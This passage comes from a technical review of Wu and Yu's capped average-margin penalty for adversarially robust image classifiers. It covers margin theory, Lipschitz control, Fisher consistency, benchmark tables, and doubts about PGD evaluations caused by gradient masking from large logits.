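The sign is reversed, because max(0, γ − y·h(x)) measures how far a score falls short of γ, and minimising its negative would reward shortfalls. The paper also describes the term as convex, which is true only with a plus sign. With the sign corrected, the term equals −μ times the average of min(y·h(x), γ), up to a constant, so it caps the reward at γ as intended. For an SVM with γ = 1, it multiplies the hinge loss by 1 + μ, so the term adds something new only when γ is larger. The corrected term cannot fall below zero, so the reward is no longer unbounded, but a network can still reach the threshold by scaling up its scores. Wu and Yu, who built their capped penalty for deep networks,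 divide the score by an estimate of its rate of change before applying the cap.

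## Wu and Yu's capped margin penalty for deep networks

Wu and Yu based their penalty on the observation that a classifier's minimum margin can rise throughout ordinary training while its average margin falls. They concluded that the objective needs a separate term for the average margin. The evidence is clearest for linear classifiers, where theory predicts the final boundary and every margin has an exact formula.

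### Minimum and average margin in logistic regression

The theory comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied gradient descent on linear classifiers w·x whose loss has an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x)). If some linear classifier separates the training data and the step size is small enough, the weights after t steps are

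w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the SVM's, and the boundary depends only on the direction. Gradient descent therefore maximises the minimum margin even though the loss contains no margin term.

This happens because, once all the scores are large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−score). The examples with the lowest scores outweigh the rest, so w becomes a combination of the points nearest the boundary, as in an SVM. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the minimum margin approaches its best possible value much more slowly, with a gap that shrinks like 1/log t. If the classifier has an intercept b, treated as the weight of a constant input, the limit differs slightly from the usual SVM because it minimises ‖w‖²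 + b² instead of ‖w‖². In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, momentum left the limit unchanged, but the Adam optimiser led to a different boundary.

Wu and Yu trained a logistic regression by gradient descent to separate MNIST zeros from ones, which a linear classifier can do perfectly. The minimum margin rose until it approached the SVM's, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. The smallest change needed to move an image to the decision boundary became harder to see. Overfitting does not explain this, since the test error never rose and the average margin fell on test images too.

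If training starts from zero weights, the average margin must fall somewhat (own derivation). At w = 0 the loss has the same slope for every example, so the first step points along Σ yᵢxᵢ. This direction gives the largest possible signed average margin, so the average can't rise above that value later. In Olfat and Aswani's worked example, half the training points lie at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) and the other half at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The first step gives a minimum margin of 1.34 and an average of 5.59, while in the limit of training the minimum is 2.24 and the average 3.35 (own calculation). The MNIST experiment shows that the decline is large on real images and continues long after the classifier has stopped making errors.

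Wu and Yu claim that the two margins conflict on real data, but not that they always conflict. On a highly symmetric data set, for instance, one boundary can maximise both.

### Estimated distances in six larger models

They then trained multiclass logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units, and a convolutional network, each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. To estimate distances, they used a bound that Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*:

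distance ≥ min{ min over k ≠ ŷ of (f_ŷ(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k , r }

Here f_k(x) is the score of class k and ŷ is the predicted class. L_k is a local Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the difference between the scores of ŷ and k can change within a distance r of x. Wu and Yu set r = 5 and estimated L_k as the largest gradient norm at 51,200 random points within that distance. For the networks, they repeated the estimate at ten epochs between 1 and 200, using 500 randomly chosen examples.

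A sampled maximum can miss the steepest point, which makes L_k too small and the estimated distance too large. Goodfellow (2018) raised this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. CLEVER, a robustness score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), also relies on sampled gradients. In Goodfellow's counterexample, a fragile network first rounds its input to a grid of fixed values. Almost every sampled gradient is then zero, so the network looks perfectly robust.

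*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up paper, responds that CLEVER avoids saturated output units by using logits, and samples so many random points that some are likely to fall outside a masked region. The same argument applies to Wu and Yu's estimates, and they report that doubling the number of points changed little. But that is only weak evidence that the estimates are reliable, because an attack can find steep regions that random points almost never hit.

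The large ball causes an error in the opposite direction. A steep region anywhere within 5 units of x raises L_k and lowers the estimate, even though the average margins that Wu and Yu report for their CIFAR-10 networks are all below 0.6. If the samples are uniform, nearly all of them lie close to the surface of the ball. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, only about one point in 10²⁷ falls within 4.9 units of the centre (own calculation). The estimates therefore reflect slopes at very noisy images, and their trend over training is more informative than their level.

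In all three CIFAR-10 models, the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell, and the average kept falling after the training and test errors had levelled off. Two of the three MNIST models behaved the same way. The third, the convolutional network, differed only in its average margin, which stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. Wu and Yu suspect that their estimate is too inaccurate to show a trend in so narrow a range.

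The curves are harder to interpret for models that still make training errors. The minimum margin is then negative and measures how far the worst mistake lies inside the wrong class, so a rise may be ordinary learning and not the effect that Soudry and colleagues describe. The longer paper also averages absolute distances, so moving the boundary towards a misclassified example lowers the average even though the classifier is improving. The workshop version uses signed distances instead.

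Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) independently found the same decline with a different estimator in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They measured distances with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to that classifier's boundary. DeepFool can only overestimate the margin. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the average margin of a convolutional network jumped after the first epoch and then declined while the test error was still improving. They doubt that the network lacked the capacity for larger margins, because the same architecture kept a much higher average margin when PGD examples replaced half of each training batch. The same replacement nearly doubled the average ℓ2 margin of a fully connected MNIST network.

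Other evidence suggests the MNIST exception may be real. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) trained an MNIST convolutional network for 10,000 epochs, using a learning-rate schedule that reduced the loss to about 10⁻⁸⁸². Its robust accuracy under a strong ℓ2 attack was clearly higher than at epoch 38 on both training and test images, although clean test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

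Lyu and Li's theory also shows why implicit margin maximisation means less for robustness in deep networks. They consider homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Once such a network fits its training data, further training tends to raise the normalised margin, which is the smallest training score divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. The normalised margin is a distance in input space only for linear classifiers. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment it grew 21-fold, but they note that robustness did not grow as much.

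*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) later studied two-layer ReLU networks on well-separated clusters in d dimensions. It proved that training leads to networks that classify new data well but whose predictions change after a perturbation much smaller than √d, even though other networks of the same kind resist perturbations of order √d. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved a similar result. These theorems support adding an explicit term for input-space distance, but they do not show that the average margin must fall during training.

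### The capped distance as a ramp loss

Wu and Yu's general objective is

minimise (1/n) Σ φ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) − λ · (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ] · min(dᵢ, τ)

where φ is the ordinary loss and dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the boundary. The indicator 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ] is 1 for correctly classified examples and 0 for the others, so the rewarded quantity is the mean capped margin.

For a linear classifier with two classes and no intercept, Wu and Yu fix ‖w‖ = 1. The score t = y·w·x is then exactly the signed margin, and scaling up the weights cannot increase the reward. With the hinge function H_s(t) = max(0, s − t), the penalty can be written as

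−min(max(t, 0), τ) = H_τ(t) − H_0(t) − τ

(The paper prints +τ at the end, which changes only a constant.) The difference between the two hinges is known as a ramp loss:

| Signed margin t | H_τ(t) | H_0(t) | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | τ − t | −t | τ |
| 0 to τ | τ − t | 0 | τ − t |
| Above τ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ramp has a slope only between 0 and τ, so it affects only examples that are already correct and not yet at the cap. Only the ordinary loss corrects mistakes. No example can change the penalty by more than λτ, whereas Olfat and Aswani's linear term rewards larger margins without limit. However, the ramp isn't convex, so training may end in a local minimum that is not the best solution.

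Fixing ‖w‖ = 1 also makes the ordinary loss a function of the margin t. The logistic loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^t), which is 0.5 at the boundary and drops below the ramp's slope, Wu and Yu's λ of 0.1, at t = ln 9, or about 2.2. The ramp is steeper than the logistic loss only between 2.2 and the cap (own calculation), so it mainly affects examples that are already fairly far from the boundary.

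### The objective for deep networks

In a deep network, Wu and Yu replace the input-space distance with a feature-space margin. With Φ(x) again for the features that enter the last layer and w_k for the weights of class k, they compute for each training example

gᵢ = min over k ≠ yᵢ of (w_yᵢ − w_k)·Φ(xᵢ)

and minimise

Σᵢ [ φ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) − λ · min(max(gᵢ, 0), τ) ] + β · Σ_l ‖W_l W_lᵀ − I‖²_F

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries.

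The last term is an orthogonality penalty, meant to keep the features from changing too fast with the input. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms up to the last hidden layer bounds the Lipschitz constant K of the features. If the rows of W_l are perpendicular and have length 1, then W_l W_lᵀ = I and the spectral norm is 1. If this holds in every layer, K is at most 1, and the feature-space margin is a lower bound on the input-space margin. Wu and Yu divide by an estimated Lipschitz constant when they measure distances but not in the objective, so they rely on this penalty to keep K near 1.

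Wu and Yu took the idea from *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), which kept weight matrices approximately orthogonal so that each layer's Lipschitz constant stayed below 1. They added an explicit reward for the margin.

All their models use λ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, but the cap varies:

| Model | Cap τ |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10; one hidden layer on MNIST | 5 |
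| Convolutional network on MNIST; one hidden layer and convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| LeNet (two convolutional layers) and a smaller version of it | 40 |
| ConvNet (five convolutional layers) | 50 |

Wu and Yu explain that the layer norms are not exactly 1 and their product grows with depth, so deeper networks need a larger cap. They tuned the cap τ to the same order of magnitude as the network's Lipschitz constant K. If the two are equal, a margin that reaches the cap guarantees an input distance of about τ/K = 1. The objective requires no attack during training, and they report roughly the same training time as for an ordinary network.

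### What Fisher consistency does and does not guarantee

Wu and Yu prove that adding the ramp preserves Fisher consistency. A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a free choice of score at every input, gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always predicts the more probable label.

Consider one input at which the label is +1 with probability η, and let α be its score. Write ψ for the ramp H_τ − H_0 and ℓ = φ + λψ for the combined loss. The expected loss at this input is

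C(α) = η·ℓ(α) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−α)

The paper's definition has ℓ(1 − α) in the second term, but the proof uses ℓ(−α). Wu and Yu assume that φ is continuous, decreasing and bounded below, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and hinge losses both qualify.

Suppose that η > 1/2, so the best prediction is +1. For any negative score α,

C(α) − C(−α) = (2η − 1) · (ℓ(α) − ℓ(−α)) > 0

because ℓ never increases and falls strictly just above zero. Every negative score is therefore worse than its mirror image. A score of zero is not optimal either, since C changes at a rate of (2η − 1)·φ′(0) − λη as α rises from zero, and this is negative. It remains to exclude negative scores that come arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a small positive α₀, every score below −α₀ has an expected loss at least (2η − 1)·(ℓ(0) − ℓ(α₀)) above the minimum. Between −α₀ and 0 the loss is continuous and attains its lowest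 value, which the previous two steps show to be too high. The best score is therefore positive, and the case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

The result holds for every λ, including zero. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the penalised and ordinary losses therefore lead to the same Bayes-optimal predictions, and the penalty adds no robustness. Any gain in practice must come from finite data or a limited class of models. Fisher consistency can even be a drawback for robustness. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal classifier is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker can make it err almost every time.

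The proof also depends on choosing the score at each input independently, but distances are not independent because all inputs share the same boundary. Suppose that 90% of inputs lie at x = 1 with label +1 and 10% at x = 0 with label −1, and set λ = 0.1 and τ = 5. A classifier that gets both points right must have a boundary between them, so their distances to the nearest boundary add up to at most 1 and the mean capped margin is at most 0.9. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no boundary, and its mean capped margin is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The larger margin lowers its objective by at least 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36, while the logistic loss on the misclassified point can add as little as about 0.07 (own calculation). The classifier with 10% errors therefore has the lower objective, however much data there is.

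Wu and Yu's general objective, with true distances, is therefore not Fisher consistent. The theorem covers the ramp applied to free scores, which could be +5 and −5 at the two points. It also covers only two classes and omits the orthogonality penalty, so it does not apply directly to the objective for deep networks.

### How closely the penalty tracks the input-space margin

Wu and Yu describe g as a distance in feature space, but their formula doesn't divide each score difference by ‖w_y − w_k‖, as Hein and Andriushchenko's exact ℓ2 distance for a linear classifier does. Wu and Yu normalise each weight vector to length 1, but the difference between two such vectors can still have any length from 0 to 2.

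This can change which rival class looks closest. Take w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.8, 0.6), w₃ = (−1, 0) and features Φ = (1, −1), with class 1 as the true class. The score differences are 0.8 for class 2 and 2 for class 3, so g is 0.8 and comes from class 2. After the division, the distances are 1.26 and 1, so the nearest boundary is with class 3 (own calculation).

The omission matters less if the orthogonality penalty works, because that penalty includes the last layer. Any two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so g is then √2 times the true feature-space margin for every example, and this constant factor only rescales λ and τ.

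It is less clear that the orthogonality penalty can keep the layer norms near 1. If a layer stretches one direction by a factor s, the penalty is 0.001·(s² − 1)². If a typical example's margin runs along this direction and would be 1 without the stretching, the reward is 0.1·s up to the cap, and the reward minus the penalty is largest at s ≈ 3. If nine directions have to stretch together, as ten classes may require, the optimum is s ≈ 1.6 (own calculation). These values assume that the loss is averaged over examples; the printed objective sums it, which makes the orthogonality penalty relatively weaker. The network can therefore increase g substantially by stretching its features, without moving the boundary away from any input.

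A matrix with more rows than columns, such as the 1,024 × 784 weight matrix of the MNIST network's hidden layer, cannot satisfy W Wᵀ = I. This is harmless because, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) show in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, penalties on the rows and on the columns differ only by a constant, so the matrix that minimises the penalty still has a spectral norm of 1.

Convolutional layers are a more serious problem. Such a layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Wu and Yu flatten the filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and penalise that matrix, but its norm is not the norm of the convolution. For example, a single 3 × 3 filter with all nine entries equal to 1/3 flattens to a row of length 1, so the penalty is zero. But on an image of constant brightness, the layer triples the signal everywhere except at the edges, because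 each output is the sum of nine equal inputs multiplied by 1/3 (own calculation). The norm of the flattened matrix does not account for the overlap between neighbouring patches, which makes each pixel contribute to nine outputs.

Wang and colleagues prove that, when patches overlap, orthogonal flattened filters are necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution. They propose a penalty that also compares shifted copies of the filters. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), a paper on an optimiser that orthogonalises weight updates, points out that flattening cannot distinguish a 3 × 3 convolution with 8 input channels from a 1 × 1 convolution with 72. As its title indicates, flattening can still work well in practice, but the margin penalty cannot guarantee any distance without a valid bound on K.

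The error has known limits. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) shows that the flattened norm is never larger than the true norm. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, proved that the true norm is at most √(hw) times the flattened norm for filters of height h and width w. They assumed that images wrap around at the edges, but *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) derives the same kind of bound for ordinary convolutions. The true norm of a 3 × 3 layer can therefore be up to 3 times its flattened norm.

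Real networks come fairly close to this limit. Singla and Feizi list exact norms for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. The true norm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the flattened one in its sixteen 3 × 3 layers, and 3.9 times in its 7 × 7 first layer (own calculation from the published norms). That network had no orthogonality penalty, so the ratios in Wu and Yu's models may differ.

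These factors multiply with depth. In a network with five 3 × 3 layers whose flattened filters are perfectly orthogonal, the bound on K is 3⁵ = 243, so a feature-space margin of 50 guarantees an input distance of only about 0.2 (own calculation). The true distance may be much larger, because a product of layer norms is often a loose bound. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that certified defences avoid this by controlling the Lipschitz constant tightly and building the certificate into the training loss. Wu and Yu's penalty controls the constant only loosely, so it can increase the feature-space margin without increasing the input-space margin comparably.

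## How Wu and Yu's penalty scored against other defences

Wu and Yu ran two comparisons. The first compared their penalty with ordinary training and with the orthogonality penalty alone, which isolates the effect of rewarding the margin. The second compared it with three published defences. Both used PGD attacks in the ℓ2 norm, with 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

### What the margin term adds to Lipschitz control

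In these tables, "Lipschitz only" means the full objective without the margin reward, and all accuracies are percentages. The MNIST results are:

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | Estimated average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Ordinary | 98.24 | 89.26 | 49.23 | 15.78 | 5.06 | 0.80 |
| One hidden layer | Lipschitz only | 95.99 | 91.12 | 80.62 | 60.56 | 34.07 | 1.36 |
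| One hidden layer | Average margin | 96.01 | 91.18 | 81.01 | 62.93 | 38.44 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 99.14 | 95.95 | 90.48 | 88.72 | 87.52 | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Lipschitz only | 99.29 | 97.21 | 87.83 | 58.30 | 26.96 | 1.34 |
| Convolutional | Average margin | 99.25 | 97.90 | 97.60 | 97.51 | 97.33 | 1.40 |

On CIFAR-10, where the budgets are smaller, Wu and Yu found:

| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | Estimated average margin |
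|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Ordinary | 54.04 | 39.77 | 26.67 | 16.77 | 9.95 | 0.17 |
| One hidden layer | Lipschitz only | 50.09 | 46.23 | 41.65 | 37.09 | 32.62 | 0.45 |
| One hidden layer | Average margin | 50.36 | 46.28 | 42.81 | 39.06 | 35.67 | 0.54 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 78.77 | 54.32 | 39.81 | 37.14 | 36.27 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional | Lipschitz only | 80.54 | 70.84 | 58.72 | 44.82 | 32.54 | 0.26 |
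| Convolutional | Average margin | 78.12 | 69.59 | 59.84 | 49.02 | 38.65 | 0.31 |

In the networks with one hidden layer, accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, as expected. The average-margin penalty gives the highest robust accuracy at every budget, but most of the gain comes from Lipschitz control. At the largest budget, the orthogonality penalty alone raises accuracy by 29.0 points on MNIST and 22.7 on CIFAR-10, and the margin reward adds another 4.4 and 3.1, about an eighth of the total gain (own calculation). The orthogonality penalty lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10 relative to ordinary training, and the margin reward does not lower it further.

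For the convolutional networks on MNIST, Lipschitz control lowers accuracy at ε = 2.0 from 87.52% to 26.96%, yet it raises the estimated average margin from 1.01 to 1.34. Wu and Yu conclude that training must maximise the margin as well as control the Lipschitz constant. But the same results would appear if PGD worked against the Lipschitz-controlled network and failed against the ordinary one.

### Against Deep Defense, adversarial training and MMR

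The other comparison includes Deep Defense, which fine-tunes a network with a penalty on estimated distances to the decision boundary, and Mądry and colleagues' PGD adversarial training. It also includes the maximum-margin regulariser (MMR), which enlarges the region around each example where a ReLU network is linear. The comparison tests MMR on a separate, smaller network, so its scores are comparable only with the average-margin scores for that network.

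| MNIST network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Ordinary | 98.98 | 95.75 | 80.59 | 44.36 | 22.64 |
| LeNet | Deep Defense | 99.34 | 97.64 | 92.09 | 83.53 | 79.35 |
| LeNet | Adversarial training | 99.48 | 97.45 | 91.99 | 88.88 | 87.51 |
| LeNet | Average margin | 99.01 | 96.80 | 94.03 | 93.61 | 93.12 |
| Small LeNet | MMR | 97.43 | 89.90 | 58.86 | 23.95 | 6.80 |
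| Small LeNet | Average margin | 97.83 | 91.94 | 73.70 | 32.56 | 8.79 |

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 76.61 | 56.47 | 37.37 | 30.17 | 28.89 |
| ConvNet | Deep Defense | 79.10 | 68.95 | 59.51 | 56.84 | 56.38 |
| ConvNet | Adversarial training | 75.27 | 68.79 | 61.79 | 54.35 | 47.00 |
| ConvNet | Average margin | 76.77 | 68.00 | 57.87 | 52.38 | 50.03 |
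| Small LeNet | MMR | 59.07 | 49.01 | 39.42 | 30.41 | 22.53 |
| Small LeNet | Average margin | 68.40 | 61.33 | 53.84 | 46.03 | 39.05 |

Taken at face value, the results show the penalty beating the other defences on the MNIST LeNet at ε = 1.0 and above. On the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, it beats adversarial training only at ε = 0.4 and loses to Deep Defense at every ε tested. Wu and Yu call the CIFAR-10 results comparable.

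The penalty beats MMR in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the lead. At ε = 0.4, the average-margin network still correctly classifies 57% of the images it classified correctly before the attack, against 38% for MMR (own calculation). However, MMR is designed to make robustness provable, and accuracy under PGD does not measure provable robustness.

Wu and Yu also claim that their penalty takes much less training time than adversarial training or Deep Defense. Adversarial training multiplies the time of ordinary training by the number of PGD steps, typically tens or hundreds, and Deep Defense is so slow that it is practical only for fine-tuning. Wu and Yu give no measured times, but the claim is plausible, since the 40 attack steps in their adversarial-training baseline require about 41 gradient computations per batch instead of one (own calculation).

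### Accuracy that hardly falls with the budget

The most impressive scores are also the most doubtful, because accuracy barely falls as the attack budget grows. Doubling the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 lowers the accuracy of the average-margin LeNet only from 94.03% to 93.12%. If the attack found every adversarial example within its budget, these scores would mean that fewer than 1% of the test images have margins between 1 and 2, while 93% have margins above 2. On the larger MNIST convolutional network, quadrupling the budget lowers accuracy by only 0.57 points.

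The small LeNet has a similar structure with fewer filters, and Wu and Yu trained it with the same cap of 40. Its accuracy at ε = 2.0 is 8.79%, about 84 percentage points lower than the larger network's. A few extra filters are unlikely to explain that difference.

Other training methods also produce flat curves. On the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers accuracy by 1.3 points for the ordinary network, 0.5 for Deep Defense and 2.4 for the average-margin network. Only the adversarially trained network keeps losing about seven points at each step. The ranking at ε = 0.4 may therefore depend more on how badly PGD fails on each network than on how robust each network is.

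Wu and Yu considered 1,000 steps sufficient because more steps changed the accuracy little. This is weak evidence, because an attack that is stuck gives the same result no matter how many more steps it runs. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its step count.

The area identity offers an independent check. The area under the robust-accuracy curve up to ε = 2.0 is the mean capped margin, so it cannot exceed the true average margin by more than misclassified examples allow, and these networks misclassify at most 4% of clean images. Accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so multiplying the width of each interval by the accuracy at its right end gives a lower bound on the area. Joining the points with straight lines gives a more realistic value. For the MNIST networks (own calculation from the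 published accuracies):

| Network | Training | Lower bound on area | Area with straight lines | Estimated average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Ordinary | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| One hidden layer | Lipschitz only | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| One hidden layer | Average margin | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 1.81 | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Lipschitz only | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
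| Convolutional | Average margin | 1.95 | 1.96 | 1.40 |

For the four networks with steadily falling accuracy, the lower bound on the area is within 0.04 of Wu and Yu's estimate. For the two with flat curves, it exceeds the estimate by 0.80 and 0.55. This gap suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because Wu and Yu intend their estimate as a lower bound on the distance, so the true average may be larger. That bound could also be looser for some networks than for others. But the architecture alone does not explain the gap, since the Lipschitz-controlled convolutional network doesn't show one.

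Results from an attack by other researchers support the same conclusion. Wu and Yu took their convolutional architectures from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would fool ordinarily trained versions of these networks. Their attack succeeded on every image, with a mean distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 when it aimed for the easiest wrong class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports a 100% success rate on all its MNIST and CIFAR networks.

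With a mean distance of 1.36, at most 68% of the images can lie 2.0 or more from the boundary (own calculation). Wu and Yu's ordinary network supposedly keeps 87.52% of its predictions at an attack budget of 2.0. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the figures need not match exactly. Still, a mean of 1.36 is compatible with Wu and Yu's own estimate of 1.01 but not with the 1.81 implied by their PGD results.

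### How large logits can stall PGD

A likely cause is gradient masking through large logits. Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k·∇z_k

Let Δ be the gap between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. When Δ is large, 1 − p_y and the other classes' probabilities are all of order e^(−Δ) or smaller, so the whole gradient shrinks exponentially as Δ grows.

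In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculated the gap at which the computed gradient becomes exactly zero. It is about 16.6 in half precision (16-bit numbers), 103 in single precision (32-bit) and 744 in double precision (64-bit).

In single precision, which most attacks use, the gradient is already distorted at a gap of about 17. The true class's probability then rounds to 1, so the left-hand term becomes zero while the rival probabilities stay above zero (own calculation). The gradient keeps the terms that raise the rivals' scores but loses the one that lowers the true class's score, so the attack may move in a poor direction even though its gradient is not zero.

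Much smaller gaps between logits can stop an attack that doesn't rescale its gradient. PGD in the ℓ2 norm usually divides the gradient by its length, so every step is the same size. Wu and Yu don't say whether they did this or which loss they maximised. Suppose they used cross-entropy without rescaling, and the gap between the two highest logits was 10 and changed by at most 5 per unit of distance. The gradient's length would then be about 0.0002, and 1,000 steps of 0.01 times the gradient would move the image by only about 0.002 (own calculation).

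The average-margin penalty encourages large gaps between logits because it rewards a quantity close to the logit margin, and the caps of 10 to 50 on the convolutional networks allow such gaps. Ordinary training can also produce large gaps, and *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) identifies the endless growth of the weights as a cause of vanishing gradients. The orthogonality penalty limits this growth, which would explain why PGD seems to work against the networks with Lipschitz control alone.

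The small LeNet had the same cap as LeNet, but PGD still broke it on MNIST, so no simple rule fits the results. Wu and Yu do not report their networks' logit gaps, so large logits remain a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

Defensive distillation, an older defence, failed in this way. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division at test time. Carlini and Wagner found that this raised the mean sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. In most cases the gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so earlier attacks failed. Their attack used differences between logits and fooled the distilled networks on every image. The mean distance it had to move an image was 1.7 on MNIST, compared with 1.36 without distillation, and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17.

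The size of the gap varies widely between published defences. Yu and Xu plotted it for three CIFAR-10 models. It stayed below 1 for one model and below about 10 for TRADES, but most gaps were in the thousands for the third, a defence called neural level sets. Croce and Hein had used this third model to demonstrate gradient masking.

### Attack losses designed for large logits

Several attack losses avoid the problem. The simplest is the loss from Carlini and Wagner's work,

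max_{k≠y} z_k − z_y

It is the negative of the logit margin and contains no exponentials, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. However, multiplying all the logits by a constant still multiplies the loss, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause masking again. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) removes the scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

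where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 30, 10 and 5 and the true class has the highest, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8, and it stays at −0.8 if all three are multiplied by 100. It becomes positive only when the prediction is wrong.

Yu and Xu keep the cross-entropy loss but divide the logits by the current gap at every step. This makes the gap between the scaled logits always 1, close to the value where they found rounding errors to be smallest. They treat the divisor as a constant, so the attack's steps don't go towards changing it. They prefer this loss to the other two because it uses all the logits, while the others leave most of them out. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed value of 1 with a value that the attack recalculates at every step.

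On the neural level sets model, they compared the losses with 100 steps of PGD each:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12 |
| PGD, DLR | 45.10 |
| PGD, cross-entropy with the gap scaled to 1 | 40.15 |
| PGD, cross-entropy with a recalculated scale | 40.12 |
| PGD, Carlini and Wagner's loss | 40.07 |
| AutoAttack | 39.77 |

All four alternatives reveal most of the overestimate, and the differences between them are comparatively small. FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, is also unaffected. It follows the gradient of logit differences, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling the logits does not change its result.

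The flat curves are a reason for doubt. Wu and Yu's use of the ℓ2 norm is not in itself another, because Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

PGD can also fail for other reasons. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used an attack that solves for the nearest adversarial example within one linear region of a ReLU network at a time. They found that PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack can all overestimate ℓ2 robustness, especially for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and for provably robust ones. A better loss might therefore lower Wu and Yu's scores but still leave them too high.

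Neither Croce and Hein's test of more than 50 models nor the 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues includes Wu and Yu's networks, so it is unclear how far their scores would fall.

### A weak adversarial-training baseline

The adversarial training baseline may also have been trained against too weak an attack. Wu and Yu used 40 PGD steps of 0.01, with a budget of 2.0 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. If each step has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, the steps can move an image by at most 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, which is a fifth of the MNIST budget. A random starting point could lie further out, but Szegedy and colleagues had shown that random noise does little damage. On CIFAR-10, the attack can reach the edge of the budget only if all 40 steps go in the same direction.

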